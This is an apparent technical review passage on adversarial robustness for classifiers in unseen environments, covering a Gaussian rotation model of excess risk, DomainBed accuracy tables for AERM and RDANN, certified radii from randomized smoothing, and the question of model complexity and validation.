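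In the rotation model, we can treat each environment as one observation, with its adversarial error as the loss. For a classifier at a small angle θ from the best one, the average squared difference in loss is about 0.004 θ² and the excess risk is about 0.15 θ², so the condition holds. AERM would therefore also have an excess risk of order 1/t if it had unlimited examples from each environment. The condition fails for single examples with the 0–1 loss, because two classifiers an angle θ apart have different losses on a share of examples proportional to θ rather than θ². As a result, the example-level part of AERM's excess risk falls only as (tn)^{−2/3}. Averaging avoids this slower rate by using the Gaussian form of the data.

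The shape of the prior matters too. Averaging finds the best direction because rotations to the left and right are equally likely. Suppose instead that nine tenths of environments are unrotated and the rest are rotated by 60°. The average then tends to a direction of 5.2°, while the best classifier is at about 10.4°. This leaves an excess risk of about 0.0014 however many environments the learner samples.

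The calculation also relies on the inputs having two dimensions. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, study one Gaussian environment in d dimensions and prove that the best achievable excess risk under attack is of order d/n. In the rotation model, going from two dimensions to d multiplies the noise term by d − 1, since the noise can push ŵ in any direction perpendicular to the best one. With 784 dimensions and 500 examples, that term rises from 0.0005 to about 0.39, and noise alone tilts the classifier by roughly 32°. Spreading the same 500 examples over 50 environments instead of five would then make almost no difference.

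A Euclidean attack is equally strong in every direction, so all environments are equally difficult. The ℓ∞ attack that Zou and Liu use in their experiments is stronger in some directions than others, so difficulty depends on the rotation. For an ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.5, the formula that Dan and colleagues use for the optimal error gives 0.067 when the mean lies along a coordinate axis and 0.098 when a 45° rotation puts it between two axes. They also point out that the average of label times input is not the right classifier for ℓ∞ attacks, and they correct it by subtracting the most damaging permitted shift from this estimate of the mean.

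### How far the faster rate extends

For learners that adapt to each new task, a rate of 1/t in the number of training tasks t holds much more widely. In *Bayes meets Bernstein at the Meta Level*, Riou, Alquier and Chérief-Abdellatif (2023) study a learner that uses past tasks to choose the reference distribution for a PAC-Bayes method, which then trains on data from the new task. They prove that if the loss is bounded, Bernstein's condition always holds at the level of tasks, even when it fails within each task. The extra error from learning the reference distribution from t tasks is therefore of order 1/t.

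Their proof uses the fact that the learner's objective on each task is the negative logarithm of an average over the reference distribution. The logarithm's curvature plays the same role as the squared angle in the rotation model. Zou and Liu's learner doesn't adapt. If it chose a distribution over classifiers, its average risk would be a plain average over that distribution, with no curvature. A faster rate therefore has to come from the environments.

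The margin condition is another way to describe favourable data, and it limits the share of inputs whose label is close to a coin toss. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) derives the best possible rates for one environment under this condition, without assuming Gaussian data. If at most a share of order u^κ of inputs have a label probability within u of one half, the part of the rate that depends on sample size is the error in estimating those probabilities, raised to the power 1 + κ. For Gaussian classes κ is 1, which again gives a square, but the theorem doesn't cover Gaussian inputs because it assumes bounded ones.

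Their rate also has a second part, which depends on the attack radius and remains however much data the learner has, because they compare the error under attack with the best error without an attack. In a single environment of the rotation model, this permanent gap is 0.067 − 0.023 = 0.044, over 30 times the excess risk from sampling only five environments.

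## Benchmark experiments on unseen environments

Researchers estimate a network's adversarial error on photographs by attacking the trained network, because no formula gives this error. Zou and Liu did this with DomainBed, a testbed that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built to compare methods for unseen environments on equal terms. For each data set, they trained a network on all environments except one and tested it on the remaining one. They then averaged the results over the choices of test environment.

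### Accuracy under attack on five data sets

Two of the five data sets contain handwritten digits. RotatedMNIST has six environments, each with a different rotation angle, and ColoredMNIST has three, which differ in how reliably a digit's colour indicates its label. The other three data sets have four environments each. VLCS combines four collections of photographs, PACS has four artistic styles, and OfficeHome has images of 65 kinds of object in artworks, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs.

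On a scale from 0 to 1, the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.1 for the digits and 4/255 for the other images. Zou and Liu tested with 20 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD-20), twice as many as in training, and with AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. The table gives the percentage of test images that the network classified correctly, first under PGD-20 and then under AutoAttack. Zou and Liu report no AutoAttack figures for ColoredMNIST.

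| Data set | Ordinary training | AERM | RDANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| RotatedMNIST | 0.6 / 0.0 | 93.4 / 93.3 | 93.5 / 93.3 |
| ColoredMNIST | 5.8 | 51.6 | 51.1 |
| VLCS | 0.0 / 0.0 | 42.6 / 41.8 | 44.9 / 43.9 |
| PACS | 0.3 / 0.6 | 48.1 / 47.6 | 48.1 / 48.0 |
| OfficeHome | 0.4 / 0.0 | 30.2 / 29.8 | 28.6 / 27.4 |
| Average under PGD-20 | 1.4 | 53.2 | 53.3 |

Four methods designed for unseen environments had average accuracies between 1.1 and 2.7 per cent under the PGD-20 attack, hardly better than ordinary training. Without an attack, their accuracies on PACS were 83 to 86 per cent. Two further methods train on perturbed images, but they share perturbations across many images and aim to improve accuracy without an attack. Under PGD-20, which perturbs each image separately, their accuracy was below 1 per cent on VLCS, PACS and OfficeHome.

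Greater robustness came with lower accuracy on unattacked images in these three data sets. On such images from the unseen environment, AERM's accuracy was 66.7 per cent on PACS and 45.3 per cent on OfficeHome, compared with 82.2 and 66.9 per cent for ordinary training.

### Why 0.1 points cannot decide between the theorems

Zou and Liu consider RDANN the better method overall. They regard this as consistent with their claim that the bound for few environments, which inspired RDANN, converges faster than the average-case bound behind AERM.

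But the difference is tiny. The averages recomputed from the results for single environments are 53.20 per cent for AERM and 53.25 for RDANN. RDANN is ahead in 11 of the 21 test environments and behind in nine. The two methods tie on PACS overall, but RDANN is 6.7 points behind on cartoons and 5.6 ahead on sketches.

Zou and Liu tried 20 random training settings for each method but ran only one trial, because adversarial training is slow. Their results don't show how much accuracy varies between trials. Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, ran similar experiments with several random seeds. At the same radius, the standard deviation of accuracy under PGD was about 1.1 points on PACS, 1.2 on OfficeHome and 2.5 on VLCS. If Zou and Liu's results vary as much, the difference between two averages over five data sets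 has a standard deviation of at least 0.8 points, roughly 14 times the observed gap.

Even a large performance gap between the AERM and RDANN networks wouldn't favour one theorem over the other, because both theorems hold for every hypothesis in the class, including both networks. If RDANN clearly outperformed AERM, that would be evidence that aligning features helps as a training method.

### Rotated and coloured digits

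On RotatedMNIST, accuracy depends on which angle is missing from training. The second column below gives the average angle between the test environment and the five training environments.

| Test angle | Average angle to training | Ordinary training, no attack | AERM, no attack | AERM, PGD-20 | RDANN, PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 45° | 93.8 | 97.0 | 90.8 | 90.8 |
| 15° | 33° | 98.7 | 99.2 | 94.8 | 94.7 |
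| 30° | 27° | 99.2 | 99.2 | 95.6 | 95.3 |
| 45° | 27° | 99.2 | 99.0 | 95.4 | 95.6 |
| 60° | 33° | 99.0 | 99.0 | 95.1 | 95.5 |
| 75° | 45° | 95.8 | 97.2 | 88.9 | 89.0 |

Zou and Liu note that every algorithm shows this pattern, which is true for unattacked images. Under PGD-20, only AERM and RDANN show it, because the other methods score below 3 per cent at every angle. So the pattern comes from the rotation, not from RDANN's feature alignment. The attack strengthens the pattern, lowering AERM's score by 3.6 points at 45° and 8.3 points at 75°.

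Zou and Liu attribute the pattern to the average angle, but accuracy hardly changes between average angles of 27° and 33° and drops by four to six points at 45°. The two end angles, unlike the rest, also have training environments on only one side, which raised the error in the Gaussian model. An experiment with six fixed angles can't separate the two explanations.

In ColoredMNIST, a digit's shape predicts the label about 75 per cent of the time. Its colour agrees with the label in 90 per cent of images in one environment, 80 per cent in another and 10 per cent in the third. AERM's accuracy under attack in these environments is 72.3, 72.5 and 10.2 per cent respectively, so its average accuracy is not close to its accuracy in any one of them.

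When the third environment is the test environment, colour is the better clue in both training environments, but a classifier that used only colour would score 10 per cent on the test. AERM scores 10.2 per cent even without the attack, so the attack doesn't explain the low score. Each image has two colour channels, and an attacker who can change values by at most 0.1 can't move a digit from one channel to the other. Adversarial training therefore doesn't penalise the network for relying on colour.

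The bound for few environments accounts for this failure through the distance from the target to the nearest mixture of training environments. The colour classifier has an error of 0.1 to 0.2 on any mixture of the first two environments and 0.9 on the third, which is the target. If the hypothesis class contains this classifier, the distance is at least 0.7, and more images from the same two environments would not reduce it.

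### How much robustness survives in a new environment

Alhamoud and colleagues compared robustness in training environments with robustness in an unseen one. They took a network pretrained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and trained it with half the loss on unchanged images and half on images perturbed by five gradient steps within a radius of 2/255. Besides PACS, OfficeHome and VLCS, they used Terra Incognita, which has animal photographs from camera traps at four locations, and Camelyon17, which has data from four hospitals for training and one for testing.

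| Data set | No attack: training environments | No attack: unseen | AutoAttack: training environments | AutoAttack: unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 92.8 | 75.3 | 76.0 | 56.7 |
| OfficeHome | 72.0 | 52.2 | 52.3 | 34.0 |
| VLCS | 79.7 | 69.2 | 58.8 | 47.1 |
| Terra Incognita | 71.6 | 27.5 | 52.9 | 4.0 |
| Camelyon17 | 95.3 | 91.4 | 83.3 | 61.0 |

The figures for training environments come from validation images, so the drop mostly reflects the change of environment rather than overfitting to individual images. On the first four data sets, accuracy fell by similar amounts with and without the attack. On Camelyon17, it fell by 22 points under attack but by only four without, so a test on unattacked patches from the new hospital would have greatly understated the loss of accuracy under attack.

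Robustness in the training environments can also be a poor predictor of robustness in unseen environments. OfficeHome and Terra Incognita have almost the same accuracy under attack in the training environments, but in the unseen environment one keeps 34 per cent and the other 4 per cent.

Within a data set, robustness in training environments and robustness in unseen ones were more closely related. Alhamoud and colleagues also tried TRADES, a training method that penalises the network when a perturbation changes its output. At radius 2/255, TRADES was more robust than the first method in both training and unseen environments on all five data sets. On Camelyon17, it scored 85.9 per cent in the training hospitals and 67.6 per cent in the new one. Alhamoud and colleagues conclude that improving robustness in training environments consistently improves it in unseen ones. Their results at radius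 4/255 include one exception, on OfficeHome under AutoAttack, but the differences there are small compared with the variation between seeds.

That larger radius allows a direct comparison with the results of Zou and Liu, whose AERM trains only on perturbed images. Under AutoAttack, their AERM scored two to five points higher in unseen environments on PACS, OfficeHome and VLCS. Without an attack, it scored lower on all three datasets, including ten points lower on VLCS. The balance between perturbed and unchanged images in training may therefore matter more than the choice between AERM and RDANN.

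Adversarial training didn't help with unattacked images from new environments. On PACS, for example, accuracy was 75.3 per cent, compared with 80.2 after ordinary training. In earlier work on transfer learning, by contrast, adversarially trained networks often did better on a new task, but only after further training on data from that task. The effect may depend on the kind of data. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion for recordings of birds.

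### Certified robustness

An attack that fails doesn't prove that an image is safe. Alhamoud and colleagues therefore also used randomised smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and takes the network's most common prediction. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ in each coordinate and the most common prediction has probability q, with q above one half. Then no perturbation of Euclidean length less than

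$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q)$$

can change the smoothed prediction, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and q = 0.9, this *certified radius* is 0.64. They estimated q from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and allowed a failure probability of 0.001.

On PACS, the average certified radius was only about 6 per cent smaller in unseen environments than in training environments. Some of this apparent stability may come from the measure, which they describe as an average over correctly classified images. Such an average would leave out any images that the network misclassifies in the new environment. They report that certified accuracy dropped four times as much at the unseen hospital in Camelyon17 as it did on PACS.

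The experiments also tested whether visual similarity, measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), predicts how well robustness carries over. FID compares the statistics of image features in two collections, and it failed as a predictor. Photographs were the PACS style least similar to the others, yet for some changes, such as shifting the image sideways, the average certified radius was larger on unseen photographs than on the training styles. This is possibly because the network had already been trained on many photographs in ImageNet, so this environment wasn't entirely new to it.

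The failure of FID isn't evidence against Zou and Liu's bound for few environments. FID ignores labels and is the same for every hypothesis class, whereas adversarial discrepancy compares the errors of the hypotheses in the class.

### Model complexity and validation

Li and colleagues used DomainBed to test two practical consequences of their bound for learning without an attack. Because the bound has an extra complexity term for the sampling of environments, they expected the best model for new environments to be simpler than the best model for familiar ones.

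To control complexity precisely, they trained linear classifiers on features from a fixed, pretrained network. They varied a parameter C, which sets the balance between fitting the data and keeping the weights small, from 2⁻¹⁰ to 2¹⁰. On all six data sets, the best C was smaller for an unseen environment than for new images from the training environments, meaning that stronger regularisation worked better for unseen environments.

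Li and colleagues then trained small neural networks with eight methods, including ordinary training, and measured each network's complexity from its weights. Accuracy in unseen environments tended to be highest at intermediate complexity, whichever method produced the network. Ordinary training, stopped at different times, covered similar ranges of complexity and accuracy, with accuracy varying by about six points on PACS. Li and colleagues argue that complexity explains much of why methods for unseen environments rank differently between comparisons. However, the evidence is a correlation, and other effects of the training settings could contribute to it.

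The second consequence concerns how to choose C when the test environment is unavailable. One option is to validate on held-out images from the training environments. The other is to hold out a whole training environment, which is closer to the real task.

| Data set | Held-back environment | Held-back images |
|---|---|---|
| RotatedMNIST | 71.6 | 71.2 |
| PACS | 74.3 | 70.6 |
| VLCS | 80.4 | 80.5 |
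| OfficeHome | 73.6 | 73.1 |
| SVIRO | 97.2 | 95.3 |
| Terra Incognita | 45.4 | 38.8 |

These are test accuracies in per cent. The inputs were raw pixels for RotatedMNIST and features from the larger of two pretrained networks for the other datasets. In Li and colleagues, validating on a held-back environment was better than validating on held-back images in eight of the 11 comparisons and at most 0.2 points worse in the other three. The difference was largest on Terra Incognita, where validating on held-back images typically led to a C about 250 times as large as validating on a held-back environment did.

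Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had recommended validating on held-back images from the training environments. Li and colleagues blame the disagreement on the difficulty of tuning large networks with only 20 random settings. Zou and Liu validated on images from the training environments, as did Alhamoud and colleagues, so both sets of results might improve if a whole environment were held back instead. However, there are so few environments that holding one back removes much of the training data. On ColoredMNIST, it would leave only one environment for training.

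Li and colleagues didn't attack their models. Deng and colleagues provide some related evidence. They cut every digit data set to 7,438 images so that sample size couldn't explain the differences, and found that a penalty on the sum of absolute weights reduced the drop in robust accuracy from source to target. A smaller drop doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy on the target, because the penalty can also lower accuracy on the source.

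### Newer benchmarks

*OODRobustBench* (2024) is the largest benchmark for robustness under changes in the data. It covers 23 changes in the input distribution and six in the type of attack. Robustness generally falls after a change, but it correlates strongly with robustness on the original distribution. These results agree with the comparison of TRADES and the simpler method within each data set.

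Studies from 2026 mostly compare training methods on a few fixed data sets. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) uses VLCS and Terra Incognita, with ten-step attacks of radius 0.02, or about 5/255. *A Step Towards Robust Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a large pretrained model under PGD-20 on three data sets, including PACS and OfficeHome. It studies domain adaptation, though, so the target environment isn't unseen.

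*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) studies the more practical problem of detecting fake images. When the data and the attacker's model matched those used in training, adversarial training cut the attacker's success rate from 99.6 to 20.2 per cent. Training on a wider variety of attacks helped further, but the benefit shrank when the test images came from a different data set.

### Limits as a test of the theory

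The bounds on average risk assume that environments are drawn independently from a prior. Researchers chose the four environments in PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) because the styles differ in an interesting way, rather than sampling them at random from a population of styles. Averaging over the four choices of test environment therefore estimates performance on PACS, and it isn't clear what larger population the result describes.

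AERM's accuracies under PGD-20 are 24.5 per cent on art, 54.9 on cartoons, 57.6 on photographs and 55.5 on sketches. Even if we treat the four styles as random draws, the average accuracy has a standard error of about eight points. That estimate is too low because any two of the four networks share two of their three training styles, so the results aren't independent.

Accuracy can vary among unseen environments that a benchmark leaves out. *On Certifying and Improving Generalization to Unseen Domains* (2022) reports tests on extra environments, created by adding blur, noise and other corruptions at several levels of severity. Benchmark accuracy poorly predicted accuracy in these environments.

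No result on these data sets could contradict the average-case bound, because Zou and Liu never trained on more than five environments, and the bound is vacuous with so few. The experiments can show that adversarial training works far better than training without perturbed images, but not how fast the error falls as t grows.

The measured accuracies are also upper limits on the true ones, because a stronger attack might succeed where PGD-20 and AutoAttack failed. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, report that AutoAttack lowered almost all the robustness figures in a large set of published papers. They also invite attacks designed for particular defences, since future defences might adapt to AutoAttack. AutoAttack isn't always stronger than PGD. In the PACS experiments by Alhamoud and colleagues, accuracy in unseen environments was 56.7 per cent under AutoAttack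 and 55.8 per cent under PGD. Counting an image as safe only if the model classifies it correctly under both attacks would give a tighter upper limit.

### The missing experiment

Testing the rates would require measuring adversarial error while varying the number of environments t and the number of examples n separately. No published study appears to have done this. Some have varied one of the two, but without measuring error under adversarial attack. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains with Wasserstein Distributional Robustness under Limited Source Knowledge* (2022) keeps three training environments and varies the number of images per class in each from 2 to 25. Wang and colleagues varied the number of training styles, but probably changed the amount of data at the same time.

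Rotated digits would be an easy way to fill the gap. Instead of using six fixed angles, a researcher could draw hundreds from a known prior, give each its own set of digits, and train on different combinations of t and n. Testing on a separate sample of new angles would then estimate the average adversarial risk itself. With n large, raising t would show whether excess risk follows the 1/t rate of the Gaussian model or the 1/√t rate of the general bound. Either result would be compatible with the theorem, which gives only an upper bound, but a 1/t rate would show that the bound is far too loose for this kind of variation.
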